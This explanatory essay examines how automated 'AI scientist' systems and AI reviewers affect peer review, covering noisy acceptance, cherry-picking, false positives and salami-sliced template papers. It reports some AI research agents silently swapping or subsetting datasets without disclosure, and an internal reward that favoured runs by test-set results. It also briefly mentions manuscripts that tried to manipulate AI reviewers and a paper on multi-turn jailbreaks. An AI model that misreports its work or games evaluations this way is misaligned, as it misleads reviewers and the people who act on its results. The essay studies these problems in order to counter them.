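# Judging the research output of automated AI scientists when peer review can be gamed

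## How AI systems do research and how the results are judged

An AI scientist system is software that carries out most or all of a study, from the idea to the written paper. It uses large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text and code. Most of these systems study machine learning, because its experiments run entirely on a computer. Scientists judge each other's papers through peer review, in which a journal or conference sends the manuscript to a few independent specialists, who comment on it and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Many of those specialists now use an AI reviewer, an LLM that reads a paper and returns comments, a score or a verdict.

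Publications count towards jobs, promotion and grants, so authors have always had reasons to write for the reviewer. Software makes this much easier because it can produce many papers, try many analyses of the same data, and rewrite a text until an AI reviewer scores it well. Gaming means raising a paper's score or a researcher's output count without improving the research, whether or not anyone intends it.

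### One automated study, step by step

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. Its workflow is fairly typical of such systems.

The research process starts when a user names a subfield of machine learning and the model proposes hypotheses. For each one, it writes a title, an argument for why the idea is interesting, and a plan of experiments. The proposals go into a growing archive. A reviewer who later sees one idea cannot tell how many others the archive held.

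The system then searches the literature using Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and drops any idea that too closely resembles existing work. While writing the paper, it searches again, over 20 rounds, for works to cite. The reviewer sees the reference list but not the searches behind it.

Either people give the AI system a code template that reproduces a known training run, or the system writes its program from scratch. Reviewers read a description of the method and see the program only if the authors upload it.

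When the system writes its own code, it runs the experiments as a tree search, trying several versions and then branching out from the promising ones. It first does a preliminary investigation, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and finally runs "ablations", which remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. The best-performing version from each stage is the starting point for the next. Reviewers read about the surviving branch and don't see the abandoned ones.

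Then a person or the system has to choose which results go into the paper. The AI Scientist takes notes after each experiment and later writes from those notes and its plots, so readers depend on what the notes contain and what the model uses from them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, including Agent Laboratory, on an invented classification task. In one run, Agent Laboratory tested its method on only part of the data supplied. In another, it generated its own dataset, and the log gave faster training or prototyping as the reason. Neither of the resulting papers disclosed the change. People also select results. Lu and colleagues hand-picked the most promising outputs at each stage before submitting three papers to a conference workshop, where one scored above the acceptance threshold.

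The model writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template, section by section. Finally, The AI Scientist reviews its own work with a component called the Automated Reviewer, which produces five reviews and then a decision based on all five. An outside reviewer doesn't see these reviews, the decision, or any papers that the authors held back.

A trace log, which records everything an agent did during a study, would show most of what is hidden. But Luo and colleagues point out that journals and conferences mainly evaluate the final paper and occasionally the code. Some venues have begun to ask for more, and ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to include a section on how they used AI. This section is useful, but a list of the tasks an AI performed does not show how many runs the authors left out.

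### What peer reviewers check

Computer science conferences, like journals in other fields, review full papers, and acceptance counts as publication. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted 26.6% of its 24,661 submissions in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). NeurIPS, another of the largest, accepted 24.52% of 21,575 papers in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

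A paper in ICML's main track gets just under four reviews on average. ICML (2026) asks each reviewer to mark soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then give an overall score from 1 to 6, where 3 means "weak reject" and 4 means "weak accept". The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, recommends a decision. There is no fixed pass mark. NeurIPS (2026) tells area chairs in its handbook to look at the comments more than the scores, but notes that they rarely overrule a unanimous panel. The average ICML paper scored about 3.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so many papers are close enough to the line that a small change in score can affect the decision.

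Reviewers judge soundness by reading the paper and asking whether the experiments test the hypothesis and whether the claims follow from the reported results. Neither conference's instructions ask them to rerun anything. NeurIPS doesn't require them to read the supplementary material, and the handbook warns reviewers who want to run submitted code to do so in an isolated environment, because nobody has vetted it. Both conferences mention reproducibility under clear writing, where they say that a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce the results.

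Reviewers also rate their confidence on the form. A score of 3 out of 5 means that the reviewer is "fairly confident" and that mathematics or other details "were not carefully checked". A score of 4 means the reviewer is confident but not certain. Average confidence at ICML 2026 was about 3.6.

Journals rely on the same kind of reading and usually take longer. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues cite median times from submission to publication ranging from 70 to 558 days for biomedical manuscripts. They also report low agreement among journal reviewers, averaging about 0.17 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The NeurIPS conference found similar disagreement in 2021, when it had separate groups of reviewers judge the same submissions. One group rejected 52% of the papers that the other accepted, according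 to Lu and colleagues.

### How much of the reviewing AI now does

AI models already write a large share of the reviews at machine-learning conferences. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another major conference, as fully AI-generated. It found some AI involvement in more than half.

In an experiment, ICML 2026 banned some reviewers from using LLMs and let others use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to evaluate the paper. Kim and colleagues ran samples of the reviews through Pangram's detector, which classed only 52.2% as human-written for papers under the ban and 37.0% for papers under the looser policy. Detectors often mistake polished human text for machine text, so these figures may overstate how often reviewers broke the rules, but in an anonymous survey 22.5% of the reviewers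 under the ban admitted using an LLM. ICML also hid instructions in the PDFs that made an LLM insert telltale phrases into its output. This caught 398 reviewers who were also authors, and the conference rejected 497 of their own submissions.

Review scores averaged 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 without it, so the choice of policy made almost no difference. This is reassuring about AI as a reading and editing aid, but it is weak evidence about reviews written entirely by a model, because many reviewers in both groups used LLMs anyway and neither policy allowed them to leave the judgement to a model.

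Other conferences have openly brought LLMs into peer review. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a large general AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review alongside at least two human ones (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). NeurIPS (2026) set up a trial comparing unassisted reviewing with two forms of LLM assistance. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited LLM help if reviewers disclose it and also submit their own unpolished assessment.

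King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, is much less impressed. When Hamroun gave 200 articles from leading journals to four current models, one model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them and another for all of them. Verma tested six OpenAI models on 137 conference papers from 2017 and found the opposite problem, with four of the models accepting nearly all the papers.

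A review may contain excellent comments and still end in a badly calibrated verdict, and the verdict is what people try to game. For example, the Automated Reviewer inside The AI Scientist had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) of 66% on papers from 2025, the same as for human reviewers. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the human reviewers in the 2021 comparison accepted 17%. An author with many weak papers would therefore have a better chance of acceptance with the Automated Reviewer.

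### Quality, presentation and noise

A simple model helps in thinking about all this:

score = quality + presentation + noise

Quality is what the research would be worth to a reader who knew everything about how it was done. Presentation is everything else on the page that influences the reviewer: the prose, the figures, the framing, and the choice of which results to show. Noise is luck, mostly in which reviewers the paper gets. There is direct evidence for the last two terms. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an experiment in which identical scientific content got lower ratings for quality when the English did not read like a native speaker's, and the 2021 NeurIPS comparison shows how much the outcome depends on who reviews the paper.

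Suppose a paper's score is the sum of its quality, presentation and luck, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points, and 27 papers cover every possible combination once. The average paper has a quality of 1 and a score of 3. A conference accepts every paper that scores 5 or more. Four papers qualify: one has 2 points on every term, and the other three have 2 points on two terms and 1 on the remaining one. Their average quality is 1.75, so the selection does favor quality, but their presentation and luck also average 1.75. The accepted papers score 2.25 points above the average for all 27, and only 0.75 of that comes from quality. The conference also rejects six of the nine papers with the highest quality.

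The same holds more generally. If the three terms are independent and follow bell curves, then

expected quality above average = (variance of quality ÷ variance of score) × score above average

When the three terms in a score have equal variance, meaning they spread equally widely, quality accounts on average for one third of the top scorer's lead over the mean, however high the score. Picking from a larger pile therefore widens the gap between the winner's apparent and actual quality. If each term has a standard deviation of 1 point, the top scorer among 10 papers scores on average 2.7 points above the mean, of which 0.9 comes from quality. Among 1,000 papers, the top scorer averages 5.6 points above the mean, of which 1.9 comes from quality.

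The 27-paper example has so far assumed that nobody tries to influence the score. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. If one laboratory in the example has a language model rewrite all its papers, so that presentation is always worth 2 points, its acceptance rate rises from 4 in 27, about 15%, to 1 in 3, even though its research is no better. Submitting more papers also helps. A polished paper of average quality needs only good luck to be accepted, which it has one time in three, so a laboratory that submits three such papers has a 70% chance of at least one acceptance.

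The model omits the dependence between its terms. In practice, people who run careful experiments often write careful papers, so reviewers could reasonably treat good writing as a hint of good work. That hint is weaker when papers are easy to rewrite. NeurIPS forbids hidden instructions to AI reviewers, but acknowledges in its handbook a "gray zone" in which authors adjust their wording so that an LLM will judge it favourably.

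### P-values and false positives

Chance also affects the results. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. For example, a fair coin tossed ten times lands heads nine or ten times in about 1% of attempts, so someone who sees nine heads and suspects the coin favors heads can report a p-value of about 0.01. By convention, many fields call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05.

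A false positive is a statistically significant result where no effect exists. With a threshold of 0.05, a sound test produces a false positive about 5% of the time when there is no effect, so a researcher who runs twenty such tests should expect about one.

With a 5% significance threshold, more than 5% of significant findings can be false, although people often assume otherwise. If an AI scientist tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and its experiments detect a true effect 80% of the time, it will find 80 real effects and get 45 false positives from the 900 false hypotheses. More than a third of its significant findings will be wrong, even though every test was done properly. If it writes up only the significant findings, reviewers can't see the other 875 tests.

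Machine-learning papers often show that a new method beats an older one on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, without reporting a p-value. The danger is the same, because results vary with the random numbers that start a training run, and a system that tries enough variants will eventually find one that wins by luck.

### Error, gaming and fabrication

The most ordinary cause of a wrong paper is honest error, such as a bug, a misread source, or an experiment that does not test what it should. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations among the common failures of The AI Scientist. Reading or rerunning the code will often expose such mistakes.

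Fabrication means presenting made-up data or results as real. The useful check is to compare the paper with the raw outputs.

Gaming is harder to identify, since each reported number may be accurate. It also requires no bad intent. Both systems that Luo and colleagues examined have an internal reward, a score that determines which experiments go into the paper. That reward had access to results on the test data, which researchers are supposed to set aside for one final check, and it favoured runs that did well on that data even when their training or validation results were weak. The resulting paper made the method look better than it was, though nobody had told the software to cheat. Reviewers can't detect this unless they know what else the system tried.

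Fabrication is not always easy to distinguish from a shortcut. Agent Laboratory's undisclosed use of a synthetic dataset would look like fabrication if a person had done it knowingly, but judging from the log, it appears to have been a shortcut to save time. Rules on research misconduct usually depend on what the researcher knew or intended, which is an awkward test to apply to a program. The distinction matters little to a reader who wants to rely on the result, because the reported figure is misleading either way.

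### Why the stakes are higher in AI safety

AI safety research often directly informs decisions, so a false result can do more harm than in most fields, where it wastes money and time until somebody fails to repeat it. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a monitoring program catches an AI model that sabotages its work, and an automated study reports that it does. If the study tried forty versions of the test and reported only the one on which the monitor did best, the developer may release a dangerous system because of a lucky run. The error could go unnoticed until the monitor fails to prevent an accident. The developer also has a commercial interest in a favourable answer, and the agents that do the research may learn to exploit whatever score they work towards.

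## AI-written papers that passed peer review

Developers of AI scientist systems often cite peer review as proof that their systems can do real research. The best-documented case is a 2025 experiment in which Lu and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop.

A workshop is a smaller event attached to a conference, where researchers usually present early or exploratory work. This one, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative results, meaning ideas that were expected to work but didn't. It accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main ICLR conference accepted 32% that year.

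### How people chose the three papers

The AI Scientist ran all the experiments and wrote all the text, but people decided what to submit. They gave the system the workshop's theme, picked ideas that fitted it and looked feasible, and ran each idea several times. They then threw out runs whose code failed or didn't test the hypothesis, and drafts with broken citations, missing figures or the wrong length. The supplement by Lu and colleagues gives the numbers:

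| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experiment attempts | Finished manuscripts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 | Accepted |
| Label noise | 25 (shared pool) | 6 | 7 | Rejected |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Rejected |

The three submissions came from 161 ideas and 37 manuscripts. The paper that passed peer review was chosen from 24 manuscripts, and the two that failed were chosen from seven and six.

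Lu and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers, alongside others and at greater total cost. That is a good answer to the suspicion that people secretly improved the papers, but it doesn't tell us how a typical manuscript would have done. In the same team's earlier report, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), Yamada, Lange and colleagues state openly that they chose the best manuscript for each idea by its coherence and scientific quality, and that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives peer review, not how often it would.

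### What the reviewers thought

The workshop reviewed 43 papers. Its reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. One of the three AI papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand with the organisers and the ICLR leadership, because researchers had not yet decided how to treat fully automated work.

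The paper tested whether a neural network handles new combinations of familiar symbols better if its training penalises abrupt changes between the internal representations of successive symbols. It found no significant improvement. The reviewers liked the clear account of a failed idea, but asked for tests on other kinds of network and a better explanation of why the idea should have worked. One rated their confidence 2 out of 5, which on the form means that the reviewer quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper. The team inspected the code and found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which neither of the two reviews it published mentions.

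The team's own reviewers gave the paper 5 out of 10 as a workshop submission and 4 out of 10 as a conference submission. They concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main ICLR conference. Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, called the system's papers "okay but not great" in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*. He estimated that each paper takes up to 15 hours and costs about $140.

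### The Automated Reviewer

Three papers are too few to measure progress, so the team built the Automated Reviewer to score many more. It gives o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, the text of a paper and the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines. The model reviews each paper five times from the same prompt, and the reviews differ because its output is partly random. The same model then merges the five reviews into one decision. Merging removes some of the random variation but none of the biases that all five reviews share.

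Lu and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with ICLR's on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and on a set from 2025 that the model could not have seen in training. Their human benchmark was the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Treating one committee's decisions as correct, they found that the other accepted 99 of the 206 papers it should have accepted (48%) and rejected 462 of the 558 it should have rejected (83%), for a balanced accuracy of about 66%. The Automated Reviewer had the same balanced accuracy on the 2025 papers and scored 69% on the older ones.

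The Automated Reviewer and the human committee have similar averages but make very different errors. The Automated Reviewer missed only 17% of the accepted papers from 2025, far fewer than the committee did, but it accepted many more of the rejected ones.

The team also reports that the Automated Reviewer beats humans on the F1 score, which combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that were right with the share of good papers it found. The Automated Reviewer scored 0.67 on the 2025 papers, while humans scored 0.49 in the NeurIPS experiment. However, the F1 score rises when a larger share of the papers deserves acceptance, and that share was 44% in the 2025 set but 27% in the NeurIPS experiment. If the Automated Reviewer made errors at the same rates on a set with the NeurIPS share, it would score about 0.51, hardly better than the humans. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the difference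 between the two sets of papers could explain the Automated Reviewer's higher score.

Another weakness of the test is that the accepted ICLR papers were final versions, revised after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions. A reviewer that simply rewarded polish would do fairly well on it.

The verdict also shifts easily with the prompt. When the team added an instruction to reject papers in case of doubt, the model accepted 18% of the papers that had been rejected, down from 45%, with almost no change in balanced accuracy. With an instruction to accept in case of doubt, it accepted 88% of them. With its standard prompt, the Automated Reviewer rated all three workshop submissions below the conference bar. After the team recalibrated the prompt for a workshop, the reviewer accepted one, the same paper that the human reviewers had liked. This agreement is encouraging, but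 with only three papers it could easily be luck.

### Does a rising score mean better research?

Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to grade papers that The AI Scientist wrote with language models released between 2023 and mid-2025. Papers written with newer models scored higher, and the models' release dates accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Sakana AI calls this trend "a clear scaling law". Papers from the newest models in the comparison came close to workshop standard.

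I would expect some of this improvement to be real.

Newer models program better, and when the team read the papers themselves, they ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and GPT-4o second, as the scores did. But newer models also write better prose, so a higher score could come from either improvement.

The team measured the Automated Reviewer's accuracy on papers written by people, so it may not be as accurate on AI-written ones. When a person wrote the paper, good writing is a reasonable sign of good work, but a language model can write fluently about a bad experiment. When the team examined one AI-written paper closely, they found that spotting its real shortcomings took specialist knowledge, and that the Automated Reviewer had caught only some of them.

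A judge that makes random mistakes a third of the time can still rank models correctly, given enough papers, because the mistakes cancel out. A preference for fluent text matters more because it favours the newer model every time. The sample was also small, with only three or six papers for each model and version of the system.

The team's other finding, that papers improve when the system can run more experiments, has the same problem. More experiments gave one language model more candidates to choose from, and another language model graded the resulting papers. Each data point is based on 30 scores but only six papers, which the Automated Reviewer graded five times each.

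The trend therefore shows that o4-mini prefers papers written by newer models. Newer models probably do better research too, but the trend doesn't show how much better. A cleaner test would have one model write up all the others' experiments, so that the quality of the prose stayed the same. Blind human reviewers could also score a mixture of old and new papers.

### Zochi and Carl

Two companies have reported similar successes. Intology's *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025* announced that the company's system, Zochi, had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. The paper describes an automated way to "jailbreak" language models, or get them to break their safety rules, over several turns of conversation. The main conference is much more selective than a workshop. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted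 1,700 for the main conference, or about 20%.

People did more of the work than in the ICLR experiment. According to the announcement, reposted online as *Zochi publishes a paper*, they only helped prepare the manuscript, typically by making figures, formatting citations and fixing minor problems. Scientific American adds that they verified the results before submission and communicated with the reviewers. Checking the results removes the kind of error that went unnoticed in the ICLR paper, and a good reply to reviewers can rescue a borderline submission. An earlier version of the work had appeared at an ICLR workshop, and Lu and colleagues note that people steered the experiments of Zochi's workshop papers.

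Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute, got its first papers into ICLR's Tiny Papers track, as reported in AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025). Buntz (2025) reports in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically...* that workshops accepted three of its four submissions. A full-length workshop paper followed, and the company says people made only minor edits to its citations and formatting.

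Lu and colleagues are less impressed by the early papers. They say that people wrote the related-work sections and edited several other sections, that the Tiny Papers track has much lower standards than an ordinary workshop, and that each paper's reviewers recommended rejection on average. They have a competing system to promote, so their account deserves some caution, as do the companies' own accounts.

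### A conference for AI authors

Few venues accept openly AI-written papers. Yanan Sui, a workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written submissions. Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required each paper's main author to be an AI.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, by the conference's organisers (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), reports 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three AI reviewers, based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored each complete paper from 1 to 6. A human expert then read each of the 79 papers that averaged 4 or more, without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the complete submissions. Because no human expert reviewed the papers that averaged below 4, nobody knows how many good papers the AI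 reviewers turned away.

The three AI reviewers had the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned to match human scores on past ICLR papers, but GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.23. On the papers that a human also read, GPT-5's scores differed from the human's by 0.91 points on average and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either left experiments unfinished or shown only the positive results. The choice of model can move the average by almost two points on a six-point scale, so a claim of progress that rests on a single AI reviewer needs checking with others.

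Authors also had to estimate how much of the work AI had done. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. About seven of these 59 papers were accepted, or 12%, compared with about 21% of the rest. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes another AI scientist system, reports that five fully AI-generated papers were accepted. Bianchi and colleagues interpret the lower acceptance rate as a sign that better papers tended to involve more human work. This is plausible, but the estimates were self-reported, and people who put more effort into a paper may also have started with a better question.

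One of the fully AI-generated papers came from Denario and received the maximum score. Its creators say they produced it on a laptop with a very limited dataset, and that more training could substantially improve the results.

The conference also ran automated checks, which flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in 56% of the submissions because a web search found no match. The checks also caught two papers that tried to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither. Human reviewers found some of the work technically correct but uncreative. Agents4Science's public list, *Paper Submissions*, has a column for an automated audit of each paper's code next to the review scores.

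### What one acceptance proves

Peer review is noisy even when people write the papers. In 2014, the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees judge about a tenth of the submissions, an experiment described in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated it with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The committees disagreed on 26% of the papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. If the 2021 committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35%.

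An acceptance still carries some information. In 2021, when one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it about 49% of the time, compared with 15% when the first rejected it. But a second attempt helps a lot. A single committee accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, while at least one of the two accepted 34% of the same papers.

Being more selective would not have made the decisions more reliable. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and agreed on only three.

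Submitting several different papers also gives a system several chances. Suppose an AI scientist submits three papers, each with a 30% chance of acceptance. The chance that all three are rejected is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance of at least one acceptance is about 66%. With ten papers it is 97%, and at Clune's estimate of $140 each, ten papers cost $1,400. These figures assume independent outcomes, but papers from one system may share faults, which would make at least one acceptance less likely.

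An average submission to the ICLR workshop had a 70% chance of acceptance. Three average papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and the most likely result was two. The AI Scientist had one of its three papers accepted, after people had picked the best manuscripts to submit. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could do as well.

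One success in three attempts is also too little data to conclude that the system's true acceptance rate is one in three. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. Zochi's acceptance at ACL is more impressive because the bar was higher, but how much it shows also depends on how many papers Intology submitted and how many drafts people discarded first.

The ICLR experiment shows that an AI system can, without human edits, write a paper that experienced reviewers consider good enough for a workshop. This was the team's stated aim. To find out how often the system can do this, they would need to fix the number of submissions in advance and submit a random sample drawn from all its manuscripts, including ones like the 34 they left out.

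## Counting papers when one study can become many

An AI scientist system with a low acceptance rate can still build up a long list of publications if it submits enough papers. The simplest way to get more papers is to split an existing study into the smallest pieces that a journal or conference will publish, which researchers call fragmentation or "salami slicing".

Suppose an AI scientist tests a monitoring program against twelve kinds of sabotage, which gives it twelve findings. It can report them in two papers with six findings each, or write a separate paper about each one. If every paper has a 30% chance of acceptance, the expected number of acceptances is

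2 papers × 0.3 = 0.6

12 papers × 0.3 = 3.6

Splitting the study produces six times as many publications but no more published science. Each of the longer papers carries six findings, so an average of 3.6 findings reach print either way. At four reviews per paper, reviewers have to write 48 reviews instead of eight. Readers are worse off too, since someone who finds one of the short papers learns how the monitor handled only one of the twelve kinds of sabotage.

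Reviewers may well be harder on thin papers, but the acceptance rate would have to fall from 30% to 5% before the two strategies came out equal. The work of writing twelve introductions, literature reviews and sets of figures used to hold authors back, but that work is now cheap, at about $140 a paper by Clune's estimate.

### One template, thousands of papers

Template production keeps the method the same and changes the variables. It works best on large public datasets such as NHANES, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. NHANES recruits about 10,000 people every two years, interviews and examines them, and lets anyone download the results. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes building a matrix of the variables and looking for pairs with a statistically significant relationship, which requires no hypothesis.

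The latest NHANES survey has more than 700 variables, which make about 245,000 possible pairs. Most of these would be absurd topics for a paper, but an author can also vary the age group, the sex of the participants or the survey years. Free software packages download the data and run the standard analyses, and a language model can write the text. According to *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026), human time and expertise used to limit how many plausible analyses anyone could produce, which kept the volume at least partly manageable for peer reviewers.

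In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) measured how common such papers had become. They searched PubMed and Scopus for papers from January 2014 to 9 October 2024 whose titles contained "NHANES", a form of "correlation" or "association", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Two researchers screened the results, and a third reviewed their disagreements. The team kept only single-factor papers, which link one predictor, such as vitamin D, to one health condition and report a significant association.

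This left 341 papers in 147 journals. The average was four a year from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 papers in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in about the first nine months of 2024. Health research on large datasets was growing in general, but much more slowly.

Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a significant link to some predictor. Each paper tested only one link, so none corrected for the total number that researchers had tested. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as a single study and applied a standard correction for multiple testing, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Only 13 of the 28 stayed significant. A link with muscle mass did not, even though its original p-value was 0.008. Two papers had linked depression to physical activity, and only one of those results stayed significant.

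The 15 results that failed aren't necessarily false, and the correction is cautious. But it accounted for only the 28 published results, and nobody knows how many other pairs researchers tried without finding anything to publish. If they tried many, the correction was too lenient.

The team also checked which survey years were used in 14 papers on one blood measure of inflammation, and found that ten analysed only part of the available data. Two of the papers linked this measure to diabetes. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although NHANES had data for both variables from 1999 to 2020. Choosing the years gives an author another way to produce a new paper and another chance of a significant result.

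Suchak and colleagues avoid accusing individual papers of coming from a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts to researchers who need publications. Their search was narrow, so it probably missed many similar papers.

In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (2025), Maupin, Suchak and colleagues found 411 NHANES papers that used the same predictor, outcome and national population as another paper, with at most minor changes such as different survey years. One pairing of predictor and outcome appeared six times in a year. Repeats rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

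The same team then tested how hard it is to make a repeat look new. They had language models reword three published topics, altered the numbers, and ran the results through iThenticate, a program that many publishers use to detect plagiarism. No single source matched more than 5% of any manuscript, a level that publishers generally treat as harmless. Each paper took about two hours, including some manual corrections. The test covered only three manuscripts, but it shows that a plagiarism checker cannot be the main defence against repeats.

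Counting citations instead of papers wouldn't solve the problem. Maupin and colleagues describe three NHANES papers that link low vitamin D to depression, and a more thorough analysis in which the link disappears after accounting for diet quality and access to food. The three papers had 30 citations between them, while the more thorough analysis had two.

The problem extends beyond NHANES. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 health datasets for unusual growth in the number of papers using them, especially where it coincided with a change in the authors' countries and more formulaic titles. Nine datasets showed signs of mass-produced papers. Papers using those nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than the earlier trend predicted. The study didn't assess the papers' quality,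 and some of the excess is presumably good research.

### How much of this is AI?

These studies infer the use of AI from trends. None observed how the authors produced their papers, and the timing only partly fits that explanation. Single-factor NHANES papers jumped from about four a year to 33 in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only late that year. Paper mills, publication incentives and ready-made analysis software could explain why the rise began, and language models probably made it much steeper.

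Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, tried to measure AI use more directly by running an AI-text detector on 10,063 computer science papers whose titles suggested they were surveys (overviews of existing research). The scores rose after 2022, as did the number of authors who posted more than three surveys in a month with few or no collaborators. This is better evidence of AI writing, though detectors make mistakes. It is only weak evidence of who or what did the research.

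Nobody seems to have directly tested whether research agents split up their own work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) surveys the studies of AI's effect on research output and notes that none of them measured autonomous agents or checked whether the results were correct. Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment by giving agents the same results, rewarding some for the number of accepted papers and others for the overall value of the work, and comparing how many manuscripts each group writes. Until then, the case that agents split up their work rests on incentives and on what human researchers already do.

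Co-authorship is also a more innocent explanation for long publication lists. If ten researchers each write one paper alone, each can list one. If they work in pairs and still produce ten papers in total, each can list two. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, tested how much this matters by following early-career researchers through their first ten years of publishing. Those who started in 2011–2014 had 22% to 46% more papers than those who started in 1996–1999, depending on the field, but the number of authors per paper rose by 39% to 62%.

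Leibel then divided the credit for each paper among its authors, giving the first author the largest share and the last author the second largest. With three authors, the first gets about 61%, the last 28% and the middle one 11%. By this measure, output rose by 8% in chemistry and materials science, fell by 9% in the life sciences, and showed no significant change in the other three fields. The increase in chemistry disappeared when Leibel analyzed the data in other reasonable ways.

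A growing list of papers is poor evidence that a researcher has been slicing studies. However, the researchers in Leibel's study did most of their work before AI agents existed and worked at Western institutions, whereas 292 of the 316 single-factor NHANES papers from 2021 to 2024 had a main affiliation in China, so both findings can easily be true.

### What to count instead

One alternative is to count distinct claims. The study of the monitoring program would then score twelve no matter how many papers it was split into. Producing papers from a template would still raise an author's score, because a thousand trivial associations are a thousand distinct claims. Somebody also has to decide when two claims are the same. Maupin and colleagues ignored small differences in age range but treated a study of cancer survivors as a separate topic, so an author who knew that rule could pick a narrower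 group of patients to make a claim count as new.

A count of solved problems is harder to inflate than a count of papers, provided that someone else set the problems. OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and the number of open problems they settled is much more informative than the number of manuscripts. The obvious way to game a count of solved problems is to pick easy ones, or to invent problems in order to solve them. The count therefore needs a list of problems from people who get no credit for the solutions, and most fields don't have one.

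Fractional credit, as in Leibel's analysis, stops ten people from each claiming a whole paper, but it doesn't prevent fragmentation, because someone who writes twelve thin papers alone gets full credit for all twelve. It could even make matters worse by rewarding shorter author lists. Journals generally don't accept software as an author, so a researcher who replaces four colleagues with an AI agent goes from a share of the credit to all of it. Authors can also increase their own shares by leaving a junior contributor off the list.

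The best remedy for hiring and funding decisions is probably to ask candidates for a few works of their choice and read them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that the case against counting papers is older than AI, and that statements such as the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment call for judging the content of the work. Leibel quotes the physicist Peter Higgs, who said in 2013 that no university would hire him today because he wouldn't seem productive enough. Candidates who can submit only five papers have little reason to use one on a thin slice of a study, so most of the reward for splitting disappears.

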